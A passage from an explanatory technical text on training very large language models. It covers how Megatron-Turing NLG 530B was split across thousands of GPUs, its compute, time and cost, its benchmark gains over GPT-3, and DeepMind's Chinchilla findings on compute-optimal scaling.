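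Kaplan and colleagues had also estimated where their trends must fail. Under the allocation rule, the amount of text grows slowly as compute increases, and L(D) gives the lowest loss possible with that amount of text. With enough compute, L(C) gives a loss below that limit, which is impossible. The two formulas start to contradict each other at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a trillion parameters, though these figures could be ten times too high or too low. In early 2020 this point seemed "many orders of magnitude away". GPT-3 used about a third of that compute within months, and Gopher used more than half by the end of 2021. A dense model with more than 500 billion parameters would therefore be close to the size at which these formulas stopped being a reliable reason to add parameters.

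## Megatron-Turing NLG 530B: spreading one model over thousands of GPUs

In October 2021 Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. It has 105 layers and represents each token as a list of W = 20,480 numbers. These two figures determine almost all of the model's size. In a transformer of this design, each layer has about 12W² parameters, with 4W² in attention and 8W² in the two feed-forward matrices, which are each W by 4W. Each layer therefore has 5.03 billion parameters, and all 105 have 528 billion. The embedding adds about 1 billion more.

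The model was trained on Selene, an NVIDIA supercomputer with 4,480 A100 GPUs, eight in each of its 560 servers. Each server has one 25-gigabyte-per-second network card per GPU for exchanging results with other servers. TOP500's *Selene* lists it as the world's sixth-fastest supercomputer in November 2021, with a power draw of 2.6 megawatts. Caulfield's *Role of the New Machine* reports that NVIDIA doubled Selene from 280 servers during 2020 and that more than 450 people at the company were using it.

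### Memory: at least 133 GPUs

Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) count 20 bytes of memory for every parameter in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. The GPUs do most of their arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, so they hold a 2-byte copy of the parameter and a 2-byte copy of its gradient, which is how the loss would change if the parameter changed. They also keep a 4-byte copy of each, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to record very small adjustments. The Adam optimizer's two running averages take another 4 bytes each.

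At 20 bytes each, 530 billion parameters need 10.6 terabytes of memory. Each A100 in Selene has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 133 GPUs before it processes any text. A single layer needs 101 gigabytes, more than one GPU has.

Processing text takes more memory for the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. The batch for each step was 1,920 passages of 2,048 tokens. Suppose the GPUs store only the lists that pass from one layer to the next and recompute everything inside the layers. For the whole batch at once, that still takes

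1,920 passages × 105 layers × 2,048 tokens × 20,480 numbers × 2 bytes = 16.9 terabytes

which is more than the parameters, gradients and running averages together. The team avoided this by using micro-batches of one passage. The GPUs process a passage, add its gradients to a running sum, discard its activations and go on to the next, and they adjust the parameters only after all 1,920. The sum of the gradients is the same as if they had processed the batch at once, but the stored activations shrink to 8.8 gigabytes.

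Recomputation slows training, though. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) reports that it added 30% to 40% to the running time of NVIDIA's training runs. Without it, by the paper's formula, one passage would leave 432 gigabytes of activations in this model, 49 times as much as with it. The paper proposes repeating only the comparisons between tokens in attention, which produce about 65% of those activations but add just 1.6% to the operations when repeated. Together with a way of dividing the remaining activations among the GPUs that share a layer, this cut the time per step for one replica of the 530-billion-parameter model from 49.1 seconds to 37.8. The method was published in May 2022, after the model was finished.

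### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, each replica of the model processes its own share of the batch, and an all-reduce then sums the gradients across replicas. Every replica applies the same update, so their parameters stay identical.

Each additional replica needs another 10.6 terabytes of memory. The replicas must also exchange one gradient value per parameter at every step, however much text the step contains. For this model, that is 530 billion values, but the GPUs in a replica divide the work, and each exchanges gradients only with the GPUs that hold the same parameters in other replicas. In a replica of 280 GPUs, each one handles 1.9 billion values. Korthikanti and colleagues measured the delay by going from one replica to eight while keeping the amount of text per replica the same. The step lengthened only from 37.8 to 39.2 seconds.

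Batch size limits how many GPUs data parallelism can use. Each replica needs at least one passage per step, and beyond a certain batch size the model learns less well from the same text. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* gives the example of GPT-3, which was trained with a batch of 1,536 passages. Data parallelism alone could therefore have used at most 1,536 GPUs, but the paper puts the number OpenAI used at roughly 10,000.

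### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. In a model divided into four stages, stage 1 runs the first micro-batch through its layers and sends the resulting lists to stage 2. While stage 2 works on them, stage 1 starts on the second micro-batch, and the later stages overlap their work in the same way. Stage 4 calculates the loss for each micro-batch and begins the backward pass, which goes through stages 3, 2 and 1.

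Between steps the pipeline has to empty, because every stage must finish with the old parameters before any of them changes. At the start of a step, stage 4 has nothing to do until the first micro-batch has passed through the other three stages. At the end, stage 1 waits for the last backward pass to come back. Engineers call this idle time the bubble. Each stage loses the time of three micro-batches, so a step with eight micro-batches takes as long as eleven, and the GPUs work 73% of the time. In general

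efficiency = MB ÷ (MB + PP − 1)

where MB is the number of micro-batches that go through the pipeline in a step and PP is the number of stages.

The order of work affects memory too. If the stages did all the forward passes first, they would keep the activations of every micro-batch until the backward passes began. Smith and colleagues used a schedule called 1F1B (one forward, one backward), in which each stage alternates between the two once the pipeline is full. The bubble is the same size as with all the forward passes first, but no stage holds activations for more micro-batches than there are stages. According to *BSIPipe* (2026), a paper on pipeline scheduling, 1F1B has since become the usual starting point for new schedules.

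Adding stages divides the parameters among more GPUs but does not reduce the activations that the first stage stores. With twice as many stages, the first stage has half as many layers but keeps activations for twice as many micro-batches. So it always stores as many activations as the whole model would for a single micro-batch, which is the same 8.8 gigabytes for this model.

Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication than tensor parallelism. For each passage, neighbouring stages exchange 42 million numbers (2,048 tokens × 20,480), or 84 megabytes, in each direction. Tensor parallelism moves seven times that many numbers for every layer when eight GPUs share the layer. This difference affects training speed when the work is spread across servers. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to distributed training from the company Hugging Face, reports that extending a pipeline from one server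 to two slowed each GPU by 14%, while extending tensor parallelism in the same way typically slowed it by about 43%.

### Eight GPUs by 35 stages

No single form of parallelism could have trained this model. With data parallelism alone, every GPU would have to hold 10.6 terabytes. Pipeline parallelism alone could use at most 105 GPUs, one per layer, and together they have only 8.4 terabytes of memory. With tensor parallelism alone, at least 17 servers would have to share every layer and exchange data over the network four times per layer for every passage.

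Smith and colleagues therefore combined tensor, pipeline, and data parallelism. The eight GPUs in each server share each layer through tensor parallelism, which keeps the heaviest traffic on the fast links inside the server. Thirty-five servers form a pipeline, with three layers on each, so one replica of the model uses 8 × 35 = 280 GPUs. Data parallelism then adds replicas until the available GPUs run out.

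Memory probably explains the choice of 35 stages. The number of stages must divide 105 for each stage to have the same number of layers. Fifteen stages would give 120 GPUs per replica, fewer than the 133 that the parameters need. With 21 stages, each GPU would have about 17 gigabytes left for activations and everything else, and with 35 it has 42. The 1F1B schedule was just as necessary. With eight replicas, each one processes 240 passages per step, and a GPU that did all 240 forward passes first would have to store 60 gigabytes of activations on top of its 38 gigabytes of parameters, gradients and running averages.

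### More GPUs, the same batch

Smith and colleagues timed the system with 8, 10 and 12 replicas. The batch stayed at 1,920 passages, so adding replicas left each one with fewer micro-batches. The table below gives their measured teraFLOP/s and seconds per step, along with the GPU-hours per step calculated from the step times. The teraFLOP/s figures include the repeated forward pass.

| GPUs | Replicas | Micro-batches per replica | Efficiency by the formula | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Seconds per step | GPU-hours per step |
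|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,240 | 8 | 240 | 88% | 126 | 60.1 | 37.4 |
| 2,800 | 10 | 192 | 85% | 121 | 50.2 | 39.0 |
| 3,360 | 12 | 160 | 82% | 113 | 44.4 | 41.4 |

The first 560 additional GPUs shortened the step by 9.9 seconds, and the next 560 shortened it by 5.8 seconds. Using 50% more GPUs cut the step time by 26% but increased the GPU time per step by 11%. One reason is the pipeline bubble, which takes as long as processing 34 micro-batches, about 7.5 seconds, whether the replica processes 240 micro-batches or 160.

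The formula explains only part of the slowdown. It predicts that the rate per GPU should fall by 6% between 8 and 12 replicas, from 126 to about 119 teraFLOP/s, but the measured rate fell by 10%. Narayanan gives another cause in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters*, a lecture on the same methods. When each GPU has less text per step, the replicas exchange gradients more often for the same amount of work. But this exchange seems too quick to account for all of the remaining slowdown. If it takes the 1.3 seconds that Korthikanti and colleagues measured, the step with 12 replicas should have lasted about 43 seconds instead of 44.4.

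Slow machines may account for some of the rest, because every GPU waits for the slowest one and a larger group is more likely to include a slow one. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MegaScale*, found that certain servers in ByteDance's clusters took about 10% longer than others to do the same calculations. The formula also assumes that every stage takes the same time. In tests on eight GPUs, *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) found that uneven stages could raise the bubble to 30%. But the stages were the same in all three of Smith and colleagues' settings, so unevenness would have lowered all three rates by a similar proportion.

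Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern at a larger scale. They trained a 175-billion-parameter model with NVIDIA's software and a fixed batch of 6,144 passages. Training on 300 billion tokens would take 8.01 days on 3,072 GPUs and 2.37 days on 12,288. Four times as many GPUs made training 3.4 times as fast but used 18% more GPU-hours. When they instead let the batch grow with the number of GPUs, on a 530-billion-parameter model with the same 8 × 35 layout, utilisation fell by only 1.6%. They describe the fixed batch as the more realistic test, because too large a batch harms learning. Replacing Adam with another algorithm, LAMB, allowed a batch four times as large with no loss of accuracy, but they tested this on a model with only 13 billion parameters.

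Engineers can also shorten the bubble with an interleaved schedule, in which each server holds several separate groups of layers, for example layers 1, 36 and 71 instead of 1, 2 and 3. Each micro-batch then goes round the pipeline three times in shorter turns, so the bubble is a third as long, but the stages exchange three times as much data. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* reports 163 teraFLOP/s per GPU with this schedule, for a model of the same shape on 2,520 GPUs. The shorter bubble accounts for perhaps a third of the gap between that figure and 126 teraFLOP/s. The rest probably comes from other differences between the two sets of software.

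Newer schedules reduce idle time further by splitting the backward pass into two calculations. Each stage must send the gradients with respect to its inputs to the previous stage, but it can calculate the gradients of its parameters whenever its GPUs would otherwise be idle. Asynchronous pipelines remove the idle time by staying full between steps, so some calculations use slightly outdated parameters. According to *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026), 16-stage pipelines that empty between steps can still lose substantial time when they have few micro-batches.

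### The alternative: ZeRO-3

Microsoft's ZeRO offered a way to train the model without tensor or pipeline parallelism. The version that trained Turing-NLG divided Adam's running averages among the replicas. ZeRO-3 also divides the parameters and gradients, so no GPU permanently holds even one complete layer. Just before a GPU needs a layer, it collects the missing parameters from the other GPUs, then deletes them after use. It collects them again for the backward pass, after which the GPUs sum the gradients.

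This solves the memory problem, since 10.6 terabytes spread over 2,240 GPUs is under 5 gigabytes each. But every GPU has to receive the whole model. At 2 bytes per parameter, that is about 1 terabyte for the forward pass and another for the backward pass. Exchanging gradients adds a similar amount. The 8 × 35 layout sends well under 100 gigabytes per GPU between servers in a comparable step.

NVIDIA's engineers tested both on a 530-billion-parameter model and estimated how long 300 billion tokens would take:

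| GPUs | Passages per GPU at a time with ZeRO-3 | Days with ZeRO-3 | Days with the 8 × 35 layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 (ZeRO-3) or 560 (8 × 35) | 4 | 169 | 156 |
| 1,120 | 2 | 137 | 80 |
| 2,240 | 1 | 140 | 42 |

With ZeRO-3, doubling the GPUs from 1,120 to 2,240 saved no time. Each GPU had half as much text to process but still had to receive the same terabytes of data, so its speed fell from 98 to 48 teraFLOP/s.

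The test with 2,240 GPUs is the least favourable one for ZeRO-3. A GPU can collect the next layer's parameters while it computes the current layer, but this hides the delay only if the current layer takes long enough, and with one passage per GPU it does not. With four passages per GPU, the 8 × 35 layout was only 24% faster per GPU. As a rule of thumb, *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* advises against spreading ZeRO-3 over more than 512 replicas. The engineers also tested ZeRO-3 without tensor parallelism, and acknowledge that combining the two might make it scale better. The threefold difference therefore applies to ZeRO-3 used alone with very little text per GPU. However, training a 530-billion-parameter model in weeks requires thousands of GPUs, and a batch of about 2,000 passages leaves each of them very little text.

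### Unstable training

Smith and colleagues write that keeping training stable is a fundamental challenge at this size. They found that stability depended directly on the learning rate, the initial parameters and Adam's settings.

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters, and higher values made training less stable. The team chose a rate of 5 × 10^-5 by plotting the rates OpenAI had used for the different sizes of GPT-3 and extending the trend to 530 billion parameters. They raised the learning rate gradually to this value over the first billion tokens, and raised the batch size from 32 passages to 1,920 over the first 12 billion tokens.

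The team initialized the parameters with random numbers whose standard deviation was about √(1/(3W)), or 0.004. Training failed to converge when the standard deviation was larger.

Adam divides each parameter's adjustment by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The setting β2 is the share of the old average that Adam keeps at each step. Smith and colleagues lowered it from 0.99 to 0.95, so that the average covers roughly the last 20 steps instead of the last 100. This reduced the number of spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), lowering β2 also consistently made spikes rarer in a model with 187 million parameters, so the remedy is not specific to very large models.

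*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog et al., 2023) compares training runs at Meta across four model sizes. The largest model had 546 billion parameters and 108 layers, and represented each token with as many numbers as Megatron-Turing NLG. Its loss spiked prominently even with β2 at 0.95. A 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and models with 7 and 30 billion parameters never diverged sharply. Molybog and colleagues argue that Adam can enter a state in which its updates are large but almost unrelated to the direction that would reduce the loss. They attribute the spikes to Adam because it was the only element all the large runs shared, and acknowledge that only similar runs with a different algorithm could confirm this. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the largest model's batch was also eight times as large as that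 of the next two, and the theory predicts more instability with large batches and many layers.

Most spikes in the 546-billion-parameter run disappeared on their own within about a dozen steps. For the others, the team copied a remedy from Google's PaLM, a model of similar size. Google had gone back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches. At Megatron-Turing NLG's speed on 2,240 GPUs, repeating 100 steps takes 1.7 hours, or about 3,700 GPU-hours.

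## Megatron-Turing NLG 530B: operations, GPU-hours and money

Smith and colleagues trained Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens, which took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 5.3 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^11). The comparisons between tokens in attention add only about 1% to that total. The model has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, but needed only 2.7 times as many operations because it trained on 10% fewer tokens.

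The team collected 339 billion tokens and set the learning rate to fall gradually over 340 billion, but ended the run at 270 billion. Like OpenAI, it repeated the sources it rated highly (Wikipedia 3.2 times) and used only half of its newest web pages.

### Why 126 teraFLOP/s is 30% of peak

With 2,240 GPUs, each A100 ran at 126 teraFLOP/s, about 40% of its peak of 312. That rate includes activation recomputation, which repeats the forward pass to save memory. Model utilisation excludes those repeated operations, so it was lower.

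The published figures imply that the rate of 126 teraFLOP/s per GPU includes the repeated forward pass. Each step processes 1,920 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 3.93 million tokens, and takes 60.1 seconds. At 126 teraFLOP/s each, 2,240 GPUs perform 1.70 × 10^19 operations in that time, or 8.1 per parameter per token. Training requires 6, the repeated forward pass adds 2, and the attention comparisons explain most of the remaining 0.1. Without the repeated pass, a step needs 1.25 × 10^19 operations, which is 93 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 30% of peak.

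The repeated passes bring the training total to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. *NVIDIA and Microsoft releases 530B parameter transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, multiplied the number of GPUs, their speed and the time per step to get 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP. The post found that this was 3.7 times the usual figure for GPT-3, and suggested that compute was growing slightly faster than parameters. Its total includes the repeated passes but the GPT-3 figure does not, and the like-for-like ratio is 2.7. An earlier version of Epoch AI's database, *Compute-intensive models*, also listed 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP, although the calculation in the accompanying note gives 8.59 × 10^23. Epoch AI's current table lists the lower number.

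NVIDIA soon used the same chips much more efficiently. Korthikanti and colleagues report 42.1% utilisation for a model of this size on 2,240 A100s, still with full recomputation, and 54.2% with their newer method, which repeats only a small part of the forward pass. At 54.2%, training on the 270 billion tokens would have taken 26 days instead of 48.

### Forty-eight days or three months

The run had about 68,700 steps. Multiplying by the three step times that Smith and colleagues measured gives the duration for each number of GPUs:

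| GPUs | Model utilisation | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,240 | 30% | 48 | 2.6 million |
| 2,800 | 29% | 40 | 2.7 million |
| 3,360 | 27% | 35 | 2.8 million |

The figure usually quoted is higher, at over 3 million GPU-hours. It appears in *DeepSpeed-MoE* (Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues, 2022), which reports that training took around three months on over 2,000 A100s, as part of its argument that much larger dense models were infeasible. The paper cites the model's developers, whose own description of the training process gives step times but no total duration. Samyam Rajbhandari and two co-authors also worked on the 530-billion-parameter model, so the figure may well come from direct knowledge.

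The quoted duration and GPU-hours do not quite match. Three months on 2,240 GPUs would be about 4.8 million GPU-hours, while 3 million GPU-hours would take those GPUs 56 days. That leaves about 8 days of extra GPU time to explain, plus another month in which the GPUs were presumably not training this model.

Smith and colleagues document one cause of extra GPU time. Training used small batches for the first 12 billion tokens, increasing their size in increments of 32 passages. A batch of 32 passages gives each of the eight replicas only four micro-batches to send through its 35 pipeline stages, so the GPUs work 11% of the time by the efficiency formula, 4 ÷ (4 + 34).

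The small-batch phase was short. If the team raised the batch size every 100 steps, which adds up to almost exactly 12 billion tokens, the small batches added about six hours. If each batch size got an equal share of the tokens instead, they added about a day. Each measurement of the loss on held-out text ran four full batches through the forward pass, which took roughly a minute, so even one every 100 steps would total less than half a day. Together, the documented causes explain at most a day and a half of the eight days.

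Hardware failure is the obvious candidate for the cause of the missing days, though this is an inference. Cottier and colleagues note that one or two GPUs failed each week while BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was training on 384 A100s. At the same rate, 2,240 GPUs would have 40 to 80 failures in 48 days. One failure usually stops the whole run, since every GPU depends on the others, and the engineers then restart from a saved copy of the model. Interruptions of two and a half to five hours each would account for the missing days. Loss spikes that forced the team to repeat steps could have had the same effect.

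The figure of "over 3 million" GPU-hours could also be a projection for a longer run than the one that took place, since training on all 340 billion tokens of the learning-rate schedule would have taken 60 days and 3.2 million GPU-hours. Selene had hundreds of other users inside NVIDIA, so the run may have taken the extra month because it did not have its GPUs continuously.

So 2.6 million GPU-hours is a floor, which assumes that nothing went wrong. Three million is a reasonable figure for what the run occupied.

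### About four million dollars

NVIDIA owned Selene, so the value the hardware lost during the run is a better measure of cost than rental prices. Using this amortised method, Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $4 million in 2023 dollars, compared with $2 million for GPT-3.

The prices in Cottier and colleagues' paper allow a rough check. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Its share of the server multiplies that by 1.66 and its share of the network by 1.23, which makes $30,600. The run began roughly a year after A100s became available, when by their depreciation rate 72% of the value was left, or about $22,000. The 2.6 million GPU-hours are 293 years of one GPU's time, so

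$22,000 × 293 × 0.32 ≈ $2.1 million

If energy makes up the average 9% of the total, the run cost $2.3 million, or $2.7 million if it used 3 million GPU-hours. These estimates are lower than Epoch AI's, perhaps partly because the $15,000 price is for an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, while Selene's have 80. The gap is not alarming, because Cottier and colleagues say their amortised estimates for GPU-trained models are generally accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

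Rental prices give higher estimates. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the training cost at $6.4 million, compared with $4.3 million for GPT-3. Cottier and colleagues' rental estimate for BLOOM works out to $1.71 per A100-hour. At that price, 2.6 to 3 million GPU-hours would cost $4.4 to $5.1 million.

Two models whose developers disclosed their spending give some idea of which method to trust, and the amortised estimate was too low for both. Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.98 million, more than the amortised estimate of $0.7 million and the rental estimate of $1.5 million. BLOOM's final run cost about $1.2 million if its share of the budget equalled its share of the project's energy. That is between the amortised estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million.

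Epoch AI's estimate of $4 million for Megatron-Turing NLG may instead be too high, because NVIDIA makes GPUs and did not have to pay the market price for them. Using in-house chips makes a large difference in Epoch AI's table, which puts DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, at only $600,000. Gopher ran on Google's own TPUs, which Cottier and colleagues value at about $5,000 each, between the cost of making one and the price of a comparable GPU. The $4 million is still the best single figure, but it reflects the cost to a buyer of A100s better than the cost to NVIDIA.

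Megatron-Turing NLG 530B took 2.7 times as much compute to train as GPT-3 but, by either method, cost 1.5 to 2 times as much. GPT-3 was trained on V100s, and the A100s used for Megatron-Turing NLG offered almost twice as many FLOP/s per dollar at launch prices.

These prices cover only the final run. Including experiments and failed attempts, the cost would be $5 million to $16 million, excluding salaries, based on Cottier and colleagues' range. Buying the 2,240 GPUs with their servers and network would have cost about $69 million at the 2020 price, and buying all of Selene about $137 million.

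These costs were not large for companies of this size. According to VentureBeat's *Nvidia makes massive language model available to enterprises* (2021), NVIDIA's Bryan Catanzaro, one of the model's developers, thought that a single model might eventually provide several billion dollars' worth of value, so spending a billion dollars on compute to train one could make sense within five years. A billion dollars is 250 times the estimated cost of this run.

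### What it bought over GPT-3

Smith and colleagues tested the model on much the same tasks as GPT-3, both with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with several (few-shot). The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Task | GPT-3, zero-shot | 530B, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | 530B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 76.20 | 76.56 | 86.40 | 87.15 |
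| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a passage | 60.50 | 78.20 | 77.50 | 84.83 |
| RACE-h | School reading test | 45.50 | 47.94 | 46.80 | 47.94 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 70.20 | 73.01 | 77.70 | 78.85 |
| HellaSwag | Likeliest next event | 78.90 | 80.24 | 79.30 | 82.42 |
| PiQA | Everyday physical tasks | 81.00 | 81.99 | 82.30 | 83.19 |
| ANLI, round 2 | Whether one text follows from another | 35.40 | 36.60 | 34.00 | 39.60 |
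| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense twice | 0.00 | 48.59 | 55.30 | 58.46 |

The larger model did better on every test, but on half of them the few-shot gain was less than 1.2 percentage points, with a gain of 0.75 points on LAMBADA.

BoolQ is the exception, with a zero-shot gain of 17.7 points. Much of that gain probably comes from the form of the question rather than from better reading. One solved example raised GPT-3 from 60.5% to 76.7% and the larger model from 78.2% to 82.5%, which cut the gap to under 6 points. Smith and colleagues suspect that the layout of the prompt confuses models until they see an example. GPT-3's zero on WiC must come from how the test scored its answers, because guessing on a two-way choice gets about half of them right. The larger model's 48.59% is slightly below chance, so its apparent gain of almost 49 points is meaningless.

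The wording of a prompt can affect a model's score more than hundreds of billions of extra parameters. Gopher, which is about half the size of Megatron-Turing NLG, scored 71.6% on RACE-h with a different prompt format, 24 points higher than the larger model. On the four tests where the zero-shot scores are easier to compare, Megatron-Turing NLG beat Gopher by 0.2 to 2.8 points.

The small gains are roughly what the 2020 scaling law predicts. With an exponent of 0.050, 2.7 times the compute lowers the loss by only 5%. The two models also trained on different text, so better filtering could account for some of the improvement. Models trained specifically for one task were still well ahead, scoring 91.4% on BoolQ and RACE-h and 93.9% on HellaSwag.

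Training loss fell much faster per dollar early in the run. It was 3.15 after the first billion tokens and 2.31 after 12 billion, when the run had done about 4% of its operations. The other 96% lowered it to 1.85, meaning that the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token rose from one in ten to a little under one in six.

Smith and colleagues found a larger change on HANS, which tests whether a model follows grammar or relies on the words two sentences share. The 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% without examples in the prompt, about the same as guessing, and 73.2% with them. GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, stayed near 50% however many examples it got. Without a GPT-3 score for comparison, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the last tripling in size and how much GPT-3 had already achieved.

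## Chinchilla: a 70-billion-parameter model that beat larger ones

Megatron-Turing NLG improved little on GPT-3, partly because it was trained on too little text for its size. Its training data had 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 per parameter. In March 2022 a DeepMind team, including several of Gopher's developers, published evidence that about 20 tokens per parameter is best.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how to split a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens to get the lowest loss, a question Kaplan and colleagues had answered two years earlier. They trained over 400 dense models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

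### Three estimates of the best split

For the training-curve method, the team trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters four times each, on different numbers of tokens, and recorded how the loss fell as the compute increased. The run with the lowest loss at a given amount of compute had the best model size and number of tokens for that amount. The best size and the best number of tokens both grew in proportion to C^0.50.

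In the fixed-budget method, the team trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, giving larger models fewer tokens. At each budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because the smallest models were too small to make good use of their text and the largest had too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point, which gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

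For the last estimate, the team fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because even a perfect model cannot predict the next word with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

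The best split follows by the same reasoning as for the 2020 formula. A model 1% larger with 1% less text has a second term α% lower and a third term β% higher, and at the best split the two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If α and β are equal, this stays true only if N and D grow by the same factor. If they differ, N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted values give exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

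All three estimates contradict the 2020 scaling law, under which most of any additional compute should go into parameters. With ten times the compute, Hoffmann and colleagues would make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. They also repeated the fixed-budget experiment on a different collection of web pages and on computer code, and got parameter exponents of 0.50 and 0.53.

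### Why Kaplan and colleagues found a different split

Hoffmann and colleagues had two explanations for the disagreement. The first was that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. The second was the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it over about 130 billion tokens for every model, and had taken the losses for shorter training from partway through these runs. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the losses were worse than those of runs planned to end there. This made short training look less effective than it is. Because the best runs at small budgets are short, the best model at those budgets would appear too small, and its size would seem to grow too fast as the budget increased.

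The learning-rate explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 training runs, with models of up to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the 2020 setup and then corrected one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for parameters changed as follows:

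| Change to the 2020 setup | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Count the operations in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Instead of the fitted schedule, tune the batch size and optimizer settings for each model size | 0.50 |

Fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the version that matched DeepMind's result kept the learning rate constant after the warmup. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 with a correction for batch size.

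The largest correction concerns the last layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their count, which understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Each of the 2020 runs also began with a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rose to its full value. For some small models, the warmup was longer than the best total training length.

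Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by starting from DeepMind's loss formula. They simulated training runs for models of the sizes used in 2020 and left the embedding out of the parameter count, as Kaplan and colleagues had. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78. The embedding makes up half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, but only about one part in 500 in Megatron-Turing NLG. Leaving it out therefore changed the trend among tiny models, and extending that trend to GPT-3's size led to the wrong advice.

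### Gopher's compute, a quarter of the parameters

DeepMind tested its prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as Gopher. The three estimates put the best size for that budget at between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose 70 billion and trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but represents each token with a list of numbers half as long. The 6 × N × D estimate gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. DeepMind's own, more detailed counts for Gopher are higher (5.8 to 6.3 × 10^23), so the budgets are close but perhaps not identical.

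The scores below are percentages of correct answers. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. The models' prompts included five solved examples for MMLU, some for RACE-h, and none for the other tests.

| Test | Chinchilla (70B) | Gopher (280B) | GPT-3 (175B) | Megatron-Turing NLG (530B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | not reported |
| RACE-h | 82.3 | 71.6 | 46.8 | 47.9 |
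| BoolQ | 83.7 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| Winogrande | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| LAMBADA | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| HellaSwag | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| PIQA | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on only four.

Chinchilla's scores were closer to those of Megatron-Turing NLG. It led by 0.6 points on HellaSwag and 0.8 on LAMBADA, and trailed by 0.2 on PIQA. It led by a larger 5.5 points on BoolQ, although the form of the question may again explain some of that gap. The 34-point gap on RACE-h means little, again because the prompts differed. Overall, Chinchilla seems to have matched or slightly beaten a model with 7.5 times as many parameters, while using about two-thirds as much compute.

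Besides choosing a better split between parameters and tokens for Chinchilla than for Gopher, DeepMind switched to AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In tests on models with 417 million to 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW gave a lower loss than Adam. The team didn't train a second Gopher with the new settings, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from them. A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the split better. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, the best size is 4.7 billion parameters according to the 2020 law and 2.9 billion according to the training-curve method. The team trained a model close to each size with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

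### Compute grows with the square of dense size

Twenty tokens per parameter means D = 20N, so the compute for a compute-optimal dense model is

6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

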